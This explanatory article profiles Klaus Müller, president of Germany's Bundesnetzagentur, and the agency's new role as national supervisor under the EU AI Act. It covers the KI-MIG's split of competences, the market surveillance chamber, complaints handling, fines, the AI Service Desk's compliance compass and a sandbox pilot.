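# Klaus Müller and the Bundesnetzagentur as Germany's AI Act supervisor

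## Müller's career and consumer-protection positions on algorithms

Klaus Müller, born in Wuppertal in 1971, is a German economist and Green politician. He has been president of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency in Bonn, since 1 March 2022, after running consumer organisations for sixteen years. On 29 July 2026, a German implementing law, the KI-MIG, made the agency the country's main supervisor under the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689).

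The agency's older work is regulating electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. In such markets one company often owns the only cable or track, so a regulator has to set the terms on which competitors can use it to reach customers. The agency awards mobile spectrum with coverage obligations attached, checks whether the conditions for using railway track are justified, and runs tenders for wind and solar power. It also sets the return that grid operators may earn on their equity. In October 2021 it set this at 5.07% before tax for new installations and 3.51% for old ones. A green-energy supplier took its challenge to the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) and lost (*Beschluss vom 9. September 2025*, 2025). On the Bundesnetzagentur's *President and Vice Presidents* page, Müller describes the job as stopping monopolies in network markets, "going hand in hand with consumer protection",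 and adds that Germany needs efficient regulation of digitalisation.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. Article 5 bans some practices. Companies may put high-risk systems on the market only if they meet strict requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, and *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Euronews, 2025) gives the analysis of CVs, the marking of school exams and the assessment of loan applications as examples. A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I covers goods already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and an AI component in one of these is high-risk if it has a safety function and the product needs a third-party assessment. Article 50 adds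 lighter transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images, audio and text. Most other software faces very few requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which many different applications run.

The AI Act divides supervision between the European Commission and national authorities on a different basis from its risk categories. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office also has exclusive competence over an AI system built on such a model when the same company or group developed both. The Commission also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These last two rules come from the 2026 amendment to the Act, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). National authorities supervise the rest, including some areas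 with their own sectoral supervision, as well as deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems. If a Munich insurer uses an assistant from a large American developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the insurer. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which then has four months to announce whether it will act or to give its reasons for not acting.

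In the same amendment, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Germany was one of the slow states, since the KI-MIG dates only from July 2026. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
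| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including Article 50 transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made intimate and child abuse material; end of the grace period for marking output from older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

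The high-risk delay is longer in practice than the table shows. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final compliance date. This gives developers a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, although software without such changes tends not to stay competitive for long.

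For now, a national supervisor works mainly with the bans and the transparency duties. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the original bans and the literacy rule among the provisions that already apply in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm COBALT warns companies that the extra time for high-risk systems does not extend to the transparency duties in Article 50. The literacy rule once required companies to ensure that staff knew enough about the AI they used. It now requires them to take measures that support such knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

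Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks the rule by marketing a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks it if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so accidental output does not count. The second test for providers will be hard to apply because an authority will have to judge the safeguards system by system. Under the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

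### From Kiel to Bonn

Müller studied economics and worked in a bank before going into politics. He sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 1998 to 2000, and left to become a minister in the state of Schleswig-Holstein. According to his speaker biography for the FTTH Conference, an industry meeting on fibre networks, he was minister of the environment, nature and forestry from 2000 to 2003, and then of the environment, nature conservation and agriculture until 2005. He then spent about a year in the state parliament.

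In 2006 Müller moved from policymaking to consumer advocacy. He led the consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia until 2014 and in May of that year, according to AGI's *Klaus Müller*, became executive director of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), the national umbrella body. From 2021 to 2022 he was also president of the European Consumer Organisation, which represents such groups in Brussels. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so he was a leading consumer lobbyist in Berlin and at EU level while the law he now helps to enforce was still a draft.

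Robert Habeck, then economics minister and also a Green, praised Müller's experience in running an authority, holding political office and protecting consumers in the press release that the Bundesnetzagentur (2022) issued on the day Müller took office. Russia had invaded Ukraine a week earlier, and gas supply soon dominated his work.

A long 2023 conversation between Müller and Willi Rugen, president of the economists' association bdvb, covers gas, spectrum, fibre, rail and post but not algorithms. *In Zeiten von Angst, Instabilität und Krieg stoßen Märkte an ihre Grenzen* ("In times of fear, instability and war, markets reach their limits") does, however, show how Müller thinks about regulation in general. When Rugen asked about the European cap on gas prices, Müller, a trained economist, said that markets allocate goods better than anything else in a predictable and transparent setting,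 but that the year before had brought irrational price spikes, driven mainly by speculation, that did real damage. He still shared the German government's worry that a cap might keep gas away from Europe, and was glad that the EU had set it so high that it would probably never bind.

Two other answers bear more directly on what kind of supervisor he might be. On mobile coverage, Müller said the agency was checking whether operators had met the obligations attached to their 2019 spectrum, and promised that future obligations would reflect what people experience when travelling through the countryside and would not be "theoretical". On postal services, he complained to Rugen that the agency could do little when letters arrived later than the law allows because, unlike in energy or telecoms, it could not impose sanctions. He welcomed plans to change that. His remarks about late letters don't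 establish a policy on AI, but nothing in the conversation suggests that he thinks guidance alone is enough.

### The proposed second term

On 23 November 2026 the agency's advisory board proposed keeping Müller in office until February 2032. The board has 16 members each from the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. Its chair, Mark Helfrich, a Bundestag member for the conservative CDU, praised Müller as ready to take on politically contentious issues, according to a news agency report in taz, *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026). The board cited "Fachkompetenz und Kontinuität" (expertise and continuity) as its reasons in its press release, *Beirat schlägt BNetzA-Präsident Klaus Müller für weitere Amtszeit vor* (2026).

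Helfrich's support is notable because Müller got the job while the Greens were in government, and they are now in opposition. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party, who govern with the Social Democrats, have passed up the chance to put one of their own in charge of an influential authority. The federal government still had to agree when taz ran its report, but the paper called that step a formality and expected it within weeks.

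The timing of Müller's term matters more for AI supervision than the party politics. His first five-year term ends in February 2027, nine months before the AI Act's first high-risk rules apply. He would need a second term to oversee the rules he had prepared for, and it would keep him in charge for their first four years.

The board's make-up has also raised suspicion. In the dispute over grid returns, the supplier argued that unlawful political influence from the board had pushed the rate too high. The BGH dismissed the appeal, and the contested decision predates Müller. But the agency now supervises AI that public bodies use as well as AI that companies sell, and the same charge could be made about its AI supervision.

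### What the consumer side asked of algorithms

The demands on algorithms from Müller's consumer-protection years were institutional positions, not personal statements. As head of the consumer federation vzbv, he was responsible for its positions, and he was one of the sixteen members of the Data Ethics Commission, which the federal government set up in 2018. The commission's report, with sixteen signatories, is even less of a personal statement than a vzbv position paper.

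The commission's report of October 2019 proposed grading algorithmic systems on five levels of "criticality", which combined the likelihood and severity of harm. Systems on the lowest level would need no special rules. On the second, operators would have to be transparent and publish a risk assessment, and authorities could carry out checks afterwards. The third level added approval before use. The fourth, for systems that threatened serious harm, would also give supervisors a live interface to monitor them continuously. Systems on the fifth would be fully or partly banned. The commission wanted the EU to put the basic rules into a regulation binding in every member state.

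The final AI Act has the same general shape: a regulation, graded duties and bans at the top. Grading by risk is common in product safety law, so the similarity does not prove that the EU took the idea from the German commission. The two differ considerably in the middle of the scale, where the commission wanted approval before use but the Act mostly lets providers assess their own high-risk systems. Of the systems in Annex III, the list of codes for outside assessment bodies in the Official Journal of the European Union currently covers only biometric ones, so the developer of a CV filter certifies its own product. The Act also has no live interface through which a supervisor could watch a system as it runs, although providers have to monitor their systems after sale and authorities can ask for documents and carry out inspections.

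vzbv had been making a related case since about 2017. Broadly, it wanted independent experts, with backing from the state, to be able to examine automated decisions with serious consequences for consumers, and it wanted companies to tell people when such a system was judging them. Credit scoring is the standard example: a customer who gets a refusal cannot see whether the score behind it rests on an error. The Act meets much of this on paper. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check compliance, can demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. Deployers must inform people about whom they make decisions, or prepare them, with an Annex III system.

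The Commission's 2021 draft regulated the relationship between companies and authorities and gave the people affected almost no rights they could exercise themselves. Consumer organisations, including vzbv, objected, and the final text partly addresses their objections. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 covers most kinds of Annex III system and gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Neither article lets consumers have the decision reversed; they have to use data protection or anti-discrimination law for that.

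The right to an explanation under Article 86 also covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the part of the Act that contains the rules for classifying them. An applicant whom a bank's software rejects today can probably make little use of this right before December 2027.

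## Who supervises which AI systems in Germany

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities, and Germany missed that deadline by almost a year. In 2024 the federal government considered five options: the federal data protection commissioner, the cybersecurity office, the cartel office, the Bundesnetzagentur and an entirely new body. A first draft law lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024.

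Germany has a federal data protection commissioner and 17 data protection authorities in the states. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), told journalists at a Science Media Center briefing that leaving all the work to them would have fragmented supervision considerably. He saw this as the reason the federal digital ministry wanted to gather the work in one place. In September 2025 the ministry put forward a draft that gave the Bundesnetzagentur the central role (BMDS, 2025).

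Under that draft, the agency would also have supervised high-risk AI in schools and universities. Hacker thought this was hard to reconcile with the constitution, because the states are responsible for education. The bill that the cabinet approved on 11 February 2026 left the states to supervise AI in their own bodies. In committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for an amended version, the AfD and Müller's own Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June. An attempt to call the mediation committee, which settles disputes between the two chambers, failed in July (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The KI-MIG took effect on 29 July.

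### The default and the exceptions

Section 2 of the KI-MIG (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another body. Most of Section 2 lists the exceptions.

| AI system | Authority | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything not listed below | Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(1) |
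| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | The authority already responsible for the product | § 2(2) |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity | The financial supervisor BaFin, in some cases another financial supervisor | § 2(3), (4) |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | AI market surveillance chamber at the agency | § 2(5) |
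| AI that public bodies of the states, including municipalities, offer or use | Authority under state law | § 2(6) |
| AI that federal tax authorities offer or use in administering taxes | Bundesnetzagentur, with the finance ministry's agreement | § 2(7) |
| AI that media providers offer or use for journalism or advertising | Authority under state law | § 2(8) |

The federal government defended the product rule in Bundestag paper 21/5143, its reply to the Bundesrat's objections (Bundesregierung 2026). It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI component separately from the toy or medical device around it, and that companies should keep dealing with the authority they already know. The Bundesnetzagentur is itself one of these product authorities, responsible for radio equipment.

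Product authorities also enforce the bans and the transparency duties in their own sectors, so the agency shares even today's enforcement, which mostly concerns those rules. The Bundesrat wanted the agency alone to enforce the bans, since state inspectors would otherwise have to build up expertise in a new field. The government refused because it wanted companies to deal with one authority per sector.

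If the agency believes that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. It can set the ministry a deadline, and if the deadline passes without agreement, the case moves to the ministry. The ministry can therefore take over a case against an authority in its own portfolio by not agreeing. This is hard to reconcile with Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires national authorities to work independently and impartially.

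### The chamber that Müller chairs

The AI market surveillance chamber consists of the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. Müller chairs it as president, and a successor in that office would take over the chair. The chamber decides by simple majority, so the vice-presidents can outvote the president. A tie can arise only if a member is absent or abstains, and the chair's vote then decides.

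The chamber acts "völlig unabhängig" (completely independently) and may neither seek nor accept instructions. It uses the agency's staff and resources, but employees answer only to its three members while working for it. It must report to the Bundestag on its work every year. The first report covers 2026 and is due by 31 March 2027, a month after Müller's current term ends.

The chamber has less power than its list of subjects suggests. The states are responsible whenever a state body offers or uses the system, and most German police officers, prosecutors and judges work for the states. The only public users the chamber supervises are therefore federal bodies, such as the Federal Police and the federal asylum office. It also seems to supervise the private companies that sell such systems, because the exception in § 2(6) covers only public bodies.

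### Coordination, contact and complaints

Because so many authorities are involved, the Coordination and Competence Centre (KoKIVO) at the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for keeping their interpretations of the AI Act consistent. It works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in every sector and, on request, helps other authorities with complex decisions. It must also involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states.

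Shortly before the vote, the coalition parties empowered the centre to offer training and inspection recommendations without waiting for a request, and to set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities. The recommendations are not binding, according to the Bundestag committee's report.

The agency is also Germany's single point of contact for the AI Act. It publishes a directory of the responsible authorities and passes on enquiries from the EU's AI Office and the public. Most German reports under the Act also go through it, but warnings about unlawful systems do not. If the problem extends beyond Germany, the authority in charge informs the European Commission through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

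People who suspect a breach can complain to the agency without working out which authority is responsible. The agency forwards the complaint and must tell them where it went. An authority that receives a complaint directly sends it to the agency or, if it is responsible for the matter, keeps it and sends the agency a copy. This gives the agency an overview of complaints across the country, including the many it cannot decide. The KI-MIG sets no deadline for dealing with complaints. The Greens asked for binding deadlines and regular publication of patterns in the complaints, but the committee rejected their motion.

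### Powers and fines

All the authorities have broadly the same investigative powers, which come from the EU's general rules on product checks. They can demand documents and data, inspect companies without notice, obtain products under a cover identity and order a system's withdrawal from the market. The KI-MIG lets them do some of these checks remotely, for example through a programming interface, and bring in outside technical help. The authorities may enter premises only during business hours unless there is an urgent danger to public safety.

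Authorities may not collect data from public bodies if doing so would conflict with the protection of sources or classified material, unless the authorities need the data for their work in an individual case. This exception is broad enough that it could override much of the rule. Tax offices must hand over confidential tax data if an authority explains why it needs them. The Bundesrat wanted to delete this duty and limit inspectors to examining a system's architecture, but the Bundesregierung kept it.

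Companies that want to test a high-risk system under real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox need approval from the authority responsible for it. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved. The KI-Bundesverband, an AI industry association, welcomed this rule in its *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026). The rule puts pressure on understaffed authorities, because applications can be approved without review.

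The AI Act itself sets the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000, for example for companies that withhold documents from an authority and deployers that deny people an explanation of a decision.

Public prosecutors can drop a case under the higher tiers of fines only if the authority that imposed the fine consents. The AI Act lets member states decide whether public bodies can be fined, and Germany does not allow it. An authority dealing with an unlawful system in a ministry or police force therefore has to rely on orders.

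### Four complaints

Suppose four people send the agency a complaint. For simplicity, assume that the high-risk rules already apply.

The Bundesnetzagentur supervises software that a private employer uses to reject job applications, even if the employer is a bank, because hiring has no direct connection with banking. The Bundesrat wanted BaFin to cover all AI in the companies it supervises, so that banks would not have to ask which authority is responsible for each new system. The Bundesregierung replied that BaFin would then need expertise far outside finance, and that unclear cases would be rare.

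A bank has refused the second person a loan because of an automated credit score, and the agency forwards this complaint to BaFin. The bank must comply with any order from BaFin even while challenging it. A company that challenges an order from the agency can usually wait for the outcome before complying, unless the agency has ordered immediate enforcement. The Bundesgesetzblatt lists 25 kinds of company under BaFin's AI supervision, and credit bureaus do not appear to be among them. If a credit bureau calculated the score, BaFin would check the bank's use of it, and the agency would probably check the bureau.

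The third person objects to face recognition by the Federal Police at a railway station. This complaint goes to the chamber, which can examine whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI. § 4(5) bars it from reviewing whether the police were allowed to use the system in that particular case. The AI Act generally leaves such authorisations to a court or an independent administrative authority. Before the chamber acts against the Federal Police, it must give the interior ministry, which oversees them, a chance to comment. An authority can skip this step in an emergency with other public bodies, but not with law enforcement. At best, the complaint leads to an order to correct the system or switch it off.

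The fourth person has the same objection, but to a state's police. The agency passes this complaint to whichever authority the state has chosen, and neither Müller nor the chamber has a say in the decision. If a private company supplied the software, the chamber could still examine the company. If other states buy the same product, each state's authority could reach its own view of how the police use it.

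### Whether the chamber satisfies EU law

Hacker's main objection is that a chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur may violate EU law. He reads Article 74(8) of the AI Act as reserving supervision of law enforcement, justice, elections and similar areas for data protection authorities. At the Science Media Center briefing, he said many other member states had followed the article. He also thought the rule was sensible because supervising the police is mainly a matter of fundamental rights, whereas market surveillance is built around companies that want to sell products. He was speaking about the September draft, but the chamber remained in the final law.

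The article also allows another authority, if it meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement. The Bundesrat doubted that the planned chamber would meet them and asked the government to examine whether the chamber could be set up in line with the directive and with the involvement of the data protection authorities. The government replied that it had already examined the point and that the chamber met the conditions because it was completely independent.

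The government has a good case on instructions, since the KI-MIG copies the directive's wording almost exactly. Its case is weaker on other conditions. The directive calls for members with experience in data protection in particular, staff chosen by the authority itself and a separate public budget. The chamber's members hold their seats because they run a network regulator, and they use its staff and money. The Left party objected to this overlap in the committee. The Greens wanted an independent office like the agency's existing one for supervising online platforms.

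The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* welcomed the choice of an existing independent federal authority because EU law requires independent AI supervision. But that comment concerned the agency's central role, not whether its leadership can also supervise police AI. The Commission could bring infringement proceedings and let the Court of Justice decide that question. Until it is settled, a police force or supplier can use it to contest the chamber's decisions.

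AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, had an expert at the committee's hearing on 23 March 2026, as did vzbv, Müller's former employer. AlgorithmWatch wants independent oversight of the AI that the state uses. By that standard, the finance ministry's right to take over tax cases looks worse than supervision by the chamber, whose members at least cannot receive instructions.

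### Sixteen states

The states supported central supervision rather than defending their own powers against a federal regulator. The Bundesrat, which represents them, passed a resolution that EU or federal authorities should in principle enforce the AI Act, and the Bundesregierung (2026) replied on 23 March. Four days later, the Bundesrat called for central supervision again, warning that the states would otherwise compete for the same few specialists and interpret the same rules differently.

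German states share tax software under a joint programme called KONSENS. One state develops a program and all the others use it, so up to 16 authorities might have to assess identical code. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment by the developing state's authority should apply in every state. It also wanted a clause allowing states to transfer their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. The federal government promised to examine both ideas, but neither is in the final law.

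The federal government saw serious constitutional problems with a federal authority supervising AI in state bodies. It argued that the constitution's ban on mixed administration, which keeps federal and state responsibilities apart, prevents the KoKIVO from making binding decisions for a state authority. It refused the states a twelve-month transition period because the agency would have had to stand in for them. These constraints are real, but they do not resolve the practical complaint. The government conceded that conflicting assessments could create legal uncertainty and that delays could hinder police work, and it proposed close coordination as the remedy.

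The federal government and the Bundesrat also disagreed about the cost to states and municipalities, which the government put at about €33 million a year plus a one-off €28,000. The Bundesrat said that the one-off figure did not reflect reality and that the federal government should pay. The government stood by its estimate, which was based on a survey of states that carry out 76.5% of all state market surveillance, and told the states to bear their own costs.

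Businesses made similar complaints about fragmentation, though most of them wanted the law. The KI-Bundesverband, which represents AI companies, called the division of public-sector supervision the "16-Länder-Problem". Vitako (2026), the association of municipal IT providers, feared a repeat of the legal uncertainty around the EU's data protection rules and pointed out that small municipalities often cannot assess the law alone. It wanted binding, centrally directed application of the rules. Bitkom, the main digital industry association, was more positive, stressing in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) that companies would at last know who was responsible for what.

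The effect of this fragmentation depends on a company's customers. A company that sells hiring software to private employers will deal mostly with the agency, while one that sells software to schools, public hospitals or town halls may face a different reading of the AI Act in every state.

The states may still be able to centralise supervision. On the day the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that they could delegate their AI supervision to it. The KI-MIG contains no procedure for this, so delegation would presumably require separate agreements. The federal government must also evaluate the whole structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. By then the high-risk rules for Annex III uses will have applied for less than two months, so the government will have little evidence of how the authorities handle them. A second evaluation is due by July 2029.

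In its announcement, the agency describes the division as a "hybrid approach" that puts supervision where the expertise is. Müller promised security, protection of basic rights and support for innovation in the same announcement, and called the agency "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem", but he did not comment on the states, BaFin or the chamber. He was also one of the ten experts at the March hearing, but the committee's report refers readers to the video recording and does not summarise what any of them said.

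## The AI Service Desk and Müller's view of innovation and enforcement

The agency began advising companies on the AI Act more than a year before it could enforce the law. On 3 July 2025, Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister and a member of the CDU, presented the agency's AI Service Desk at a conference in Frankfurt. His ministry's draft of the KI-MIG was still two months away, so the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) could say in its launch notice only that it was "currently set to play a key role" in implementing the Act.

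The desk is mostly a website. The agency designed it for businesses, especially small and medium-sized firms and start-ups, and for public authorities and other organisations. It offers explanations with examples, answers to common questions and links to free training courses. Users who still have questions can write to the agency.

### The compliance compass

The desk's main tool is the compliance compass, an online questionnaire. The agency's staff presented it at a network meeting in September 2025, and their slides, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (2025), promise a result in under 15 minutes. Each question comes with a short explanation and a reference to the relevant article. The full check runs in this order:

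1. Is it an AI system that the Act covers? (Articles 2 and 3)
2. Does the Act prohibit it? (Article 5)
3. Is it a high-risk system? (Article 6)
4. Do transparency duties apply? (Article 50)

Suppose a private university wants to buy software that supervises online exams through students' webcams. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A program that has learned to spot cheating from recordings of past exams fits that definition, unlike a timer that locks the exam after 90 minutes.

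The second question is harder. Article 5 bans emotion recognition in education, except for medical or safety reasons. If the software flags students who seem nervous, the university is not allowed to use it. If it only records where they look, it infers no emotion and the ban probably doesn't apply.

The third answer is fairly clear, because Annex III lists software that detects forbidden behaviour in exams. Article 6 exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. As for the fourth question, if the software includes a chatbot for students, its developer has to make sure they know they are talking to a machine.

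The university would therefore learn that the system is high-risk and also subject to a transparency duty. That duty already applies, while the high-risk requirements start in December 2027.

None of this is legally binding. On its *AI Act* page, the Bundesnetzagentur describes its information as guidance and points out that only the national courts and the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. The agency could later object to a system that had passed the compass. A saved result might still help the university, because authorities have to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

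The law firm Härting considers the compass helpful in clear-cut cases but unsuitable for complex or borderline ones, for which it recommends legal advice. Härting sells such advice, but the exam software supports its point. Whether the software is legal depends on whether it detects that a student "looks nervous" or "looks away", and the university has to work out which before the compass can help.

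The compass also covers only the AI Act, so a product can pass all four steps and still break data protection law. Filming students at home, for example, raises data protection questions. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on a data protection consultancy's blog, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI.

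### What companies told the agency

In the month the desk opened, the Bundesnetzagentur also published *KI in Unternehmen* (2025), a survey of AI use in German companies. The polling institute uzbonn interviewed 808 companies by telephone between 14 October and 6 December 2024. The sample covered six industries and four size classes but left out banks and insurers. Uzbonn oversampled companies from the rarer groups, then weighted the answers to match the real mix. About one in ten of the 8,036 addresses it started with led to a complete interview. If companies interested in AI were more willing to talk, the figures for AI use are somewhat too high.

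In the survey, 29% of companies were using AI, 65% had never used it and 6% had tried it and stopped. Companies with 250 or more employees were twice as likely to use AI as those with fewer than ten (56% against 28%). Half of the companies in knowledge-intensive services used it, compared with 16% in construction. About a third of companies could not think of any use for it.

Most of the use was modest. Six in ten users were still testing AI in pilot projects or single processes. Three quarters used it to produce text, speech, images or code, and nearly seven in ten used it in marketing and sales, where the Act usually requires no more than transparency. Only 24% of users, or about 7% of all companies, had AI in personnel management, where many of the high-risk uses are. Even there, the use may not be high-risk, for example if a company only uses a chatbot to write job advertisements.

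Companies named lack of time, a shortage of skilled staff and legal uncertainty as the main obstacles. The desk can reduce the legal uncertainty and perhaps save some time, but it can't supply skilled staff. Among companies that had given up on AI, 58% said it had not met their goals, and better legal guidance would not have changed that.

The interviews took place before the desk existed, so they can't show whether it works. The agency gave no user numbers at the launch or in its announcement of July 2026. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Lajla Fetic (2026), an expert at the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, asked the Bundestag to make the agency collect figures on the desk's users, its waiting times and the quality of its advice. She also wanted a first review after twelve months instead of three years. These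 requests seem modest, because the desk's value depends on small companies finding it.

### A sandbox without tests

In an AI regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an agreed plan while the regulator explains what the law will require. The company gets far more attention than the AI Service Desk's website can give it, along with legal protection that the desk can't offer. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaches of the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes.

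Under the Act's original timetable, every member state needed at least one sandbox by August 2026. In May 2025 the agency, the Hessian digital ministry and the federal data protection commissioner began a seven-month simulation of one with two medical-device companies. ZEVEDI, a Hessian research centre, studied the project as it ran and wrote the final report, *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* (2026).

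The simulation never reached the testing stage. Both products were early in development, and neither company had test data it could use with legal certainty. The participants worked mainly on how the AI Act fits together with the EU's rules on medical devices and data protection. Each company received an exit report with recommendations.

ZEVEDI concluded from this that the authorities should check before admitting a company that it has usable data and a product developed enough to test but still open to changes. They should choose cases in which the legal problem also affects other companies and an ordinary law firm can't easily solve it. Otherwise the sandbox becomes free consultancy for a few companies, and ZEVEDI warns about unfair competitive advantages. It also found that companies often expect more than the authorities can give. The authorities can point out requirements, but they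 do not provide legal advice in the strict sense.

The Bundesnetzagentur's guide *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025) is probably the most useful result for other companies. It sets out the high-risk requirements for AI-based medical devices and where they overlap with medical-device law. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) presents the guide as one of the project's results. However, the agency will not supervise most of the products the guide covers, because the KI-MIG leaves medical devices to the existing product authorities.

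The Bundesnetzagentur was apparently still setting up the real sandbox when the KI-MIG took effect. In its announcement of 29 July 2026, it described the AI Service Desk as already in operation and called setting up the sandbox the core of its support for innovation. The sandbox is mainly for small and medium-sized companies, which are to develop, train and test AI systems there.

Fetic doubted that the government's draft provided enough money for this. She wanted a budget for tests in simulated or real conditions, because a sandbox that offers only legal guidance gives companies little reason to join. The pilot partly supports her view, since it produced a good deal of legal guidance but no evidence about how either product behaves.

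### Müller on rules, delay and business

At the desk's launch, Müller talked about help, not enforcement. He said the aim was "to put the spotlight on the potential of artificial intelligence" and promised companies a reliable contact for questions about the new rules. Wildberger went further and presented the desk as a model for all AI supervision, which he wanted to be "business and innovation-friendly, with slim and swift structures".

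A year later, when Müller called the agency an "enabler", he put security and basic rights alongside innovation and said the goal was "a trusted environment for the development and use of AI systems". Wildberger's ministry had meanwhile continued to emphasise lean administration. In a speech that the Bundesregierung (2026) published on 20 March, the ministry's speaker told the Bundestag that the government was deliberately not creating an AI "super-authority" with a huge overhead.

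This difference is easy to overstate, because Wildberger had to win support for a law that many companies saw as a burden, and Müller had no AI powers to talk about in July 2025. But Müller has at least named basic rights as part of the agency's job, so critics can hold him to that.

Müller's most detailed remarks appear in osna.fm's *EU AI Regulation Needs Clarity, German Agency Urges*, an undated English summary. It describes the federal government as still considering a one-year delay to the strictest rules, so he probably spoke before EU negotiators agreed on a longer delay in May 2026. The summary mixes his statements with the outlet's own interpretation, so his exact position on some points is uncertain.

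Müller said that "clarity on the rules applying in Europe is crucial" if Europe wants to lead in AI. He also accepted that a delay could leave more time for technical standards and make the rules easier to implement. These positions are in tension. A company can't plan for a deadline that keeps changing, but it also can't build a compliant product efficiently without standards, which is partly why EU lawmakers later postponed the rules.

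Müller was sceptical of calls for a European rival to the large US language models. He did not yet see how such a model would make money, and encouraged European companies to build industrial applications that could earn revenue. This is an economist's opinion about industrial policy, since the agency has no say in who builds large models.

Müller also told companies that high-risk systems were a minority, according to initial assessments, and that fears of excessive bureaucracy were largely unfounded for most applications. In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt?*, researchers have since tested the first claim by using a language model to classify the riskiest application of each of 628 German AI start-ups and checking the results by hand. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups, often because the answer depended on unpublished technical details. The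 other 559 break down as follows.

| Category | Start-ups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties | 147 | 26.3% |
| Minimal or no risk | 270 | 48.3% |

Müller's claim holds up, because even if all 69 unclear cases were high-risk, the high-risk share would rise only to about a third. But the high-risk minority is much larger than the 5 to 15% of AI applications that the European Commission expected in 2021. The comparison is not exact, since start-ups are not typical of all AI developers and the researchers counted only each start-up's riskiest application.

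For the start-ups in that quarter, the fear of bureaucracy is reasonable. The institute quotes a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year on compliance for a single product. The institute also runs a publicly funded programme that helps companies comply, so it has an interest in showing that they need help. Müller's reassurance is correct for most companies, but it offers little comfort to a start-up that sells recruitment software.

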